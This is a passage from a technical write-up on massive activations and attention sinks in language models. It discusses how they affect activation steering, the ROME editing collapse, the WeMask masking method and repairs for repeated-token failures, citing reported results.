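Normalisation almost cancels a steering vector added at a spike token. In LLaMA2-7B, each coordinate of the vector is more than 100 times smaller after normalisation there than at an ordinary token, so the key and value of the attention sink hardly change. This could explain why some early experiments in GPT-2, which added the vector only at the first token, used large multipliers.

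Steering before the spike forms is riskier because the block that creates it adds an amount proportional to the squared cosine between the token's vector and the trigger direction. If steering lowered that cosine from 0.8 to 0.7 at the first token, the spike would shrink by 23%. If it raised the cosine from 0.02 to 0.2 at ordinary tokens, each would receive about 164 in a massive dimension (for an eigenvalue of 1), which is close to a massive activation. These figures come from the formula, not an experiment, but they are a reason to steer in later layers.

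*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that each attention head also passes on part of the steering vector, as a term whose direction doesn't depend on the input. Because attention weights sum to one, steering every token equally would act as a value bias. A sink weakens this effect because the steering vector is muted there, so a head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink passes on only about a tenth of the term.

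Some methods steer the queries instead. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that this redirects attention, which underlies the loss of general ability. The sink could be one reason, because its key is the same in every text. In the earlier example, where the sink receives 85% of the attention, a query shift that lowers the sink's score by 2 would cut its share to 43% and raise the ordinary tokens' share from 15% to 57%.

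There appears to be no published comparison of steering with and without the first token. The closest evidence concerns how many tokens to steer. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports a perplexity of 23.0 without steering, 48.6 with every token steered, and 27.2 with one method that steers 20% of them. These results don't show how much of the harm comes from the first token. Muting suggests that very little of it does, if the steering starts after the spike has formed.

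### States that no prompt produces

Another concern is that steering puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered vector almost surely differs from every vector that a prompt can produce. Prompts up to a given length can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space, and a steered vector would have to land exactly on one of them to match. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's state at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

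They also tested three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that would produce the observed activation. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first token whenever the activations were steered. In most cases, the nearest matches were the tokens of the original prompt.

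The theorem is about exact equality, so it applies to tiny, harmless shifts as well as destructive ones. The failure at the first token is also unsurprising, because an unsteered vector there depends on one token and so has at most one possible value per vocabulary entry. The result is a good reason not to assume that a prompt could reproduce a steered state, but it doesn't measure how abnormal that state is. For the reference direction, Tuomi's repeated-token prompt is somewhat reassuring, because it opens the gates too, without any edit.

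### ROME and the first token

Changing weights can permanently alter a constant. For example, removing a single super weight can ruin a model, partly because the spike shrinks. A less obvious case is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method that changes a single fact by editing the output matrix W of one MLP.

ROME takes the vector k of hidden activations at the last token of the fact's subject. It calls k a key, but this is unrelated to the keys in attention. It then finds an output v* that makes the model state the new fact and changes W to

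Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v*.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) investigated why a single edit sometimes ruins a model in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. They found that the released code mixed two keys: k̄, an average over prompts with random text in front of the subject, and kᵤ, which comes from the prompt alone. The denominator of the update thus became k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵤ. If the two keys are very different, this is close to zero and the update is enormous.

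| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, collapsing edits | Perplexity before | Highest after collapsing edits | Highest with k̄ throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that made the model collapse had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three new edits to GPT-2-XL. An edit about "China" at the start of a prompt raised perplexity fifty-fold, while edits about "Sri Lanka" at the start and "Germany" in the middle did no harm. The "Sri Lanka" edit was harmless because the name has more than one token, so its last token is not the first in the text.

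Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the same mistake independently. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, their combined score for edit quality was 80.2 when the code used k̄ throughout and 57.5 with the original code.

Using k̄ throughout prevents the collapse, but the edit then rarely works for the subjects that used to cause it. In GPT-2-XL, 5% of these edits succeeded, compared with over 90% of normal edits. The edited matrix responds to k̄, but a subject at the start of a text still produces kᵤ. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the test prompts, all the edits succeeded.

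Gupta and colleagues also tried using kᵤ throughout. kᵤ would match the subject's key at the start of a text, but other first tokens may have almost the same key. Yang and colleagues found that, in the edited layer of GPT-2-XL, the keys of first tokens are on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. An edit about "China" at the start of a text might therefore also affect texts that start with "Germany". The published scores don't measure this effect separately.

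### Do massive activations explain the collapse?

Yang and colleagues did not explain why the first token's key is unusual. Massive activations are a likely cause, because they make the normalised vectors of spike tokens nearly identical to each other and very different from those of ordinary tokens. The MLP's hidden activations should then also differ between spike tokens and ordinary tokens. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but several findings are consistent with it.

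The edits that ruin GPT-2-XL and GPT-J don't make LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama 3 8B collapse, because a special token comes before the subject. All three collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed that token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the special token with the sixteenth token in three models and found massive activations and attention sinks at both positions. Without the special token, the subject would therefore have massive activations.

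Another 21 of the dataset's 21,919 edits also make LLaMA2-7B collapse. Their subjects all end in a period, and Yang and colleagues did not investigate why these edits cause collapse. Massive activations may explain it. LLaMA2-7B has a spike on the first period in a text, which in the bare prompt is the subject's own period. The random prefixes that Gupta and colleagues print as examples mostly end in a period too, so adding one would move the spike to the prefix's period, and kᵤ and k̄ would differ. This explanation also fits the models that these edits don't harm. GPT-2 has a spike only on the first token, while Mistral-7B has spikes on delimiters in general, so in Mistral-7B the subject's period could have a spike with or without a prefix.

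Position encoding alone doesn't explain the collapse. Giving the first token the second token's position reduced the average perplexity after collapsing edits from 19,878 to 1,398 in GPT-2-XL, but it barely helped in GPT-J and made LLaMA2-7B slightly worse. In the encoder of T5-3B, where the first token can attend to later ones, its vectors resemble those of other tokens. Both results suggest that the collapse occurs partly because the first token in a decoder can attend only to itself, and this isolation also produces the spike.

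One finding fits the explanation less well. First-token keys become tightly clustered in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J but not in LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama 3 8B, although the explanation predicts clustering in those models too. This prediction applies only if the special token was absent from the measurement, since otherwise the subject was the second token.

A direct test would be to prevent the spike from forming at the subject and recalculate k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵤ, without making an edit. Another would be to put the subject first in Gemma-7B or either of two Gemma 2 models, without the special token. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in these models without that token, so the denominator should be normal.

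Edits that don't ruin the model can still disturb its attention. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that ROME and a related method work by drawing excessive attention to the edited subject, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. According to *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), this extra attention is a main reason edited models give the new answer to unrelated questions, and restoring the original attention largely corrects these errors. Neither paper shows that the subject acquires a massive activation or takes attention from the usual attention sink.

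### Softening the spike

Shi and colleagues edit the spike token on purpose, arguing that its fixed direction makes attention too rigid. Their method, WeMask, zeroes the dimensions of the token's vector with the largest learned scales in RMSNorm before the vector enters attention. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, with the mask applied from the layer where the spike forms onwards.

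| Dimensions masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.4% | – |
| 10% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 30% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| 100% | 37.9% | 62.2% |

The improvements are at most half a percentage point. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores, so the paper's claim of consistent gains is too strong.

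In the bottom row, masking every dimension gives the spike token a key and a value of zero, so attending to it adds nothing to the output. A model not trained with this mask loses most of its knowledge, but fine-tuning with the mask limits the loss to about two points. A model therefore seems able to unlearn most of its dependence on the spike token's key and value.

The choice of which dimensions to mask affects accuracy. Masking those with the largest activations cut accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 86.7% to 29.1%, and masking random ones cut it to 57.5%. WeMask kept it at 86.3% even with 70% of dimensions masked. One explanation is that the massive dimensions have small learned scales, as Qiu and colleagues found for outlier dimensions, so WeMask mostly spares them. But Shi and colleagues' attention maps show a weaker attention sink when the mask is applied, which would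 be surprising if all the massive values remained. A list of the masked dimensions would show whether WeMask spares the massive ones.

### Repairing the repeated-token failure

Yona and colleagues remove only the spikes that wrongly appear on repeated tokens. A model asked to repeat a word many times can start producing unrelated text. After enough repetitions, the first attention layer can no longer distinguish the repeated token from a first token, and the MLP produces a spike on it. This took about 450 repetitions in the original 7B LLaMA, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

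The repair changes one hidden unit in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B. It records the unit's value at the second token, where there is normally no spike, and writes that value at every later token. The first token keeps its spike, so the usual attention sink remains. Because the replacement is a normal value from the same text, the edit is closer to resampling than to zero ablation.

Across five benchmarks and three models, the repair changed scores by −1.8 to +1.0 points. In LLaMA2-7B no score fell by more than 0.2, while in Mistral all five fell, by 0.5 to 1.1. These benchmarks measure side effects, since ordinary questions don't repeat a word hundreds of times. The evidence that the repair works is smaller spikes and a few examples of corrected output, with no success rate.

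The repair probably also blocks the spike that LLaMA2-7B normally forms on the first period. If so, the benchmark results suggest that the model doesn't need that spike as long as the first token keeps its own. Other methods move the large activations instead of blocking them. For example, Su and colleagues describe test-time registers, which shift the activations onto a spare token that then serves as the sink.
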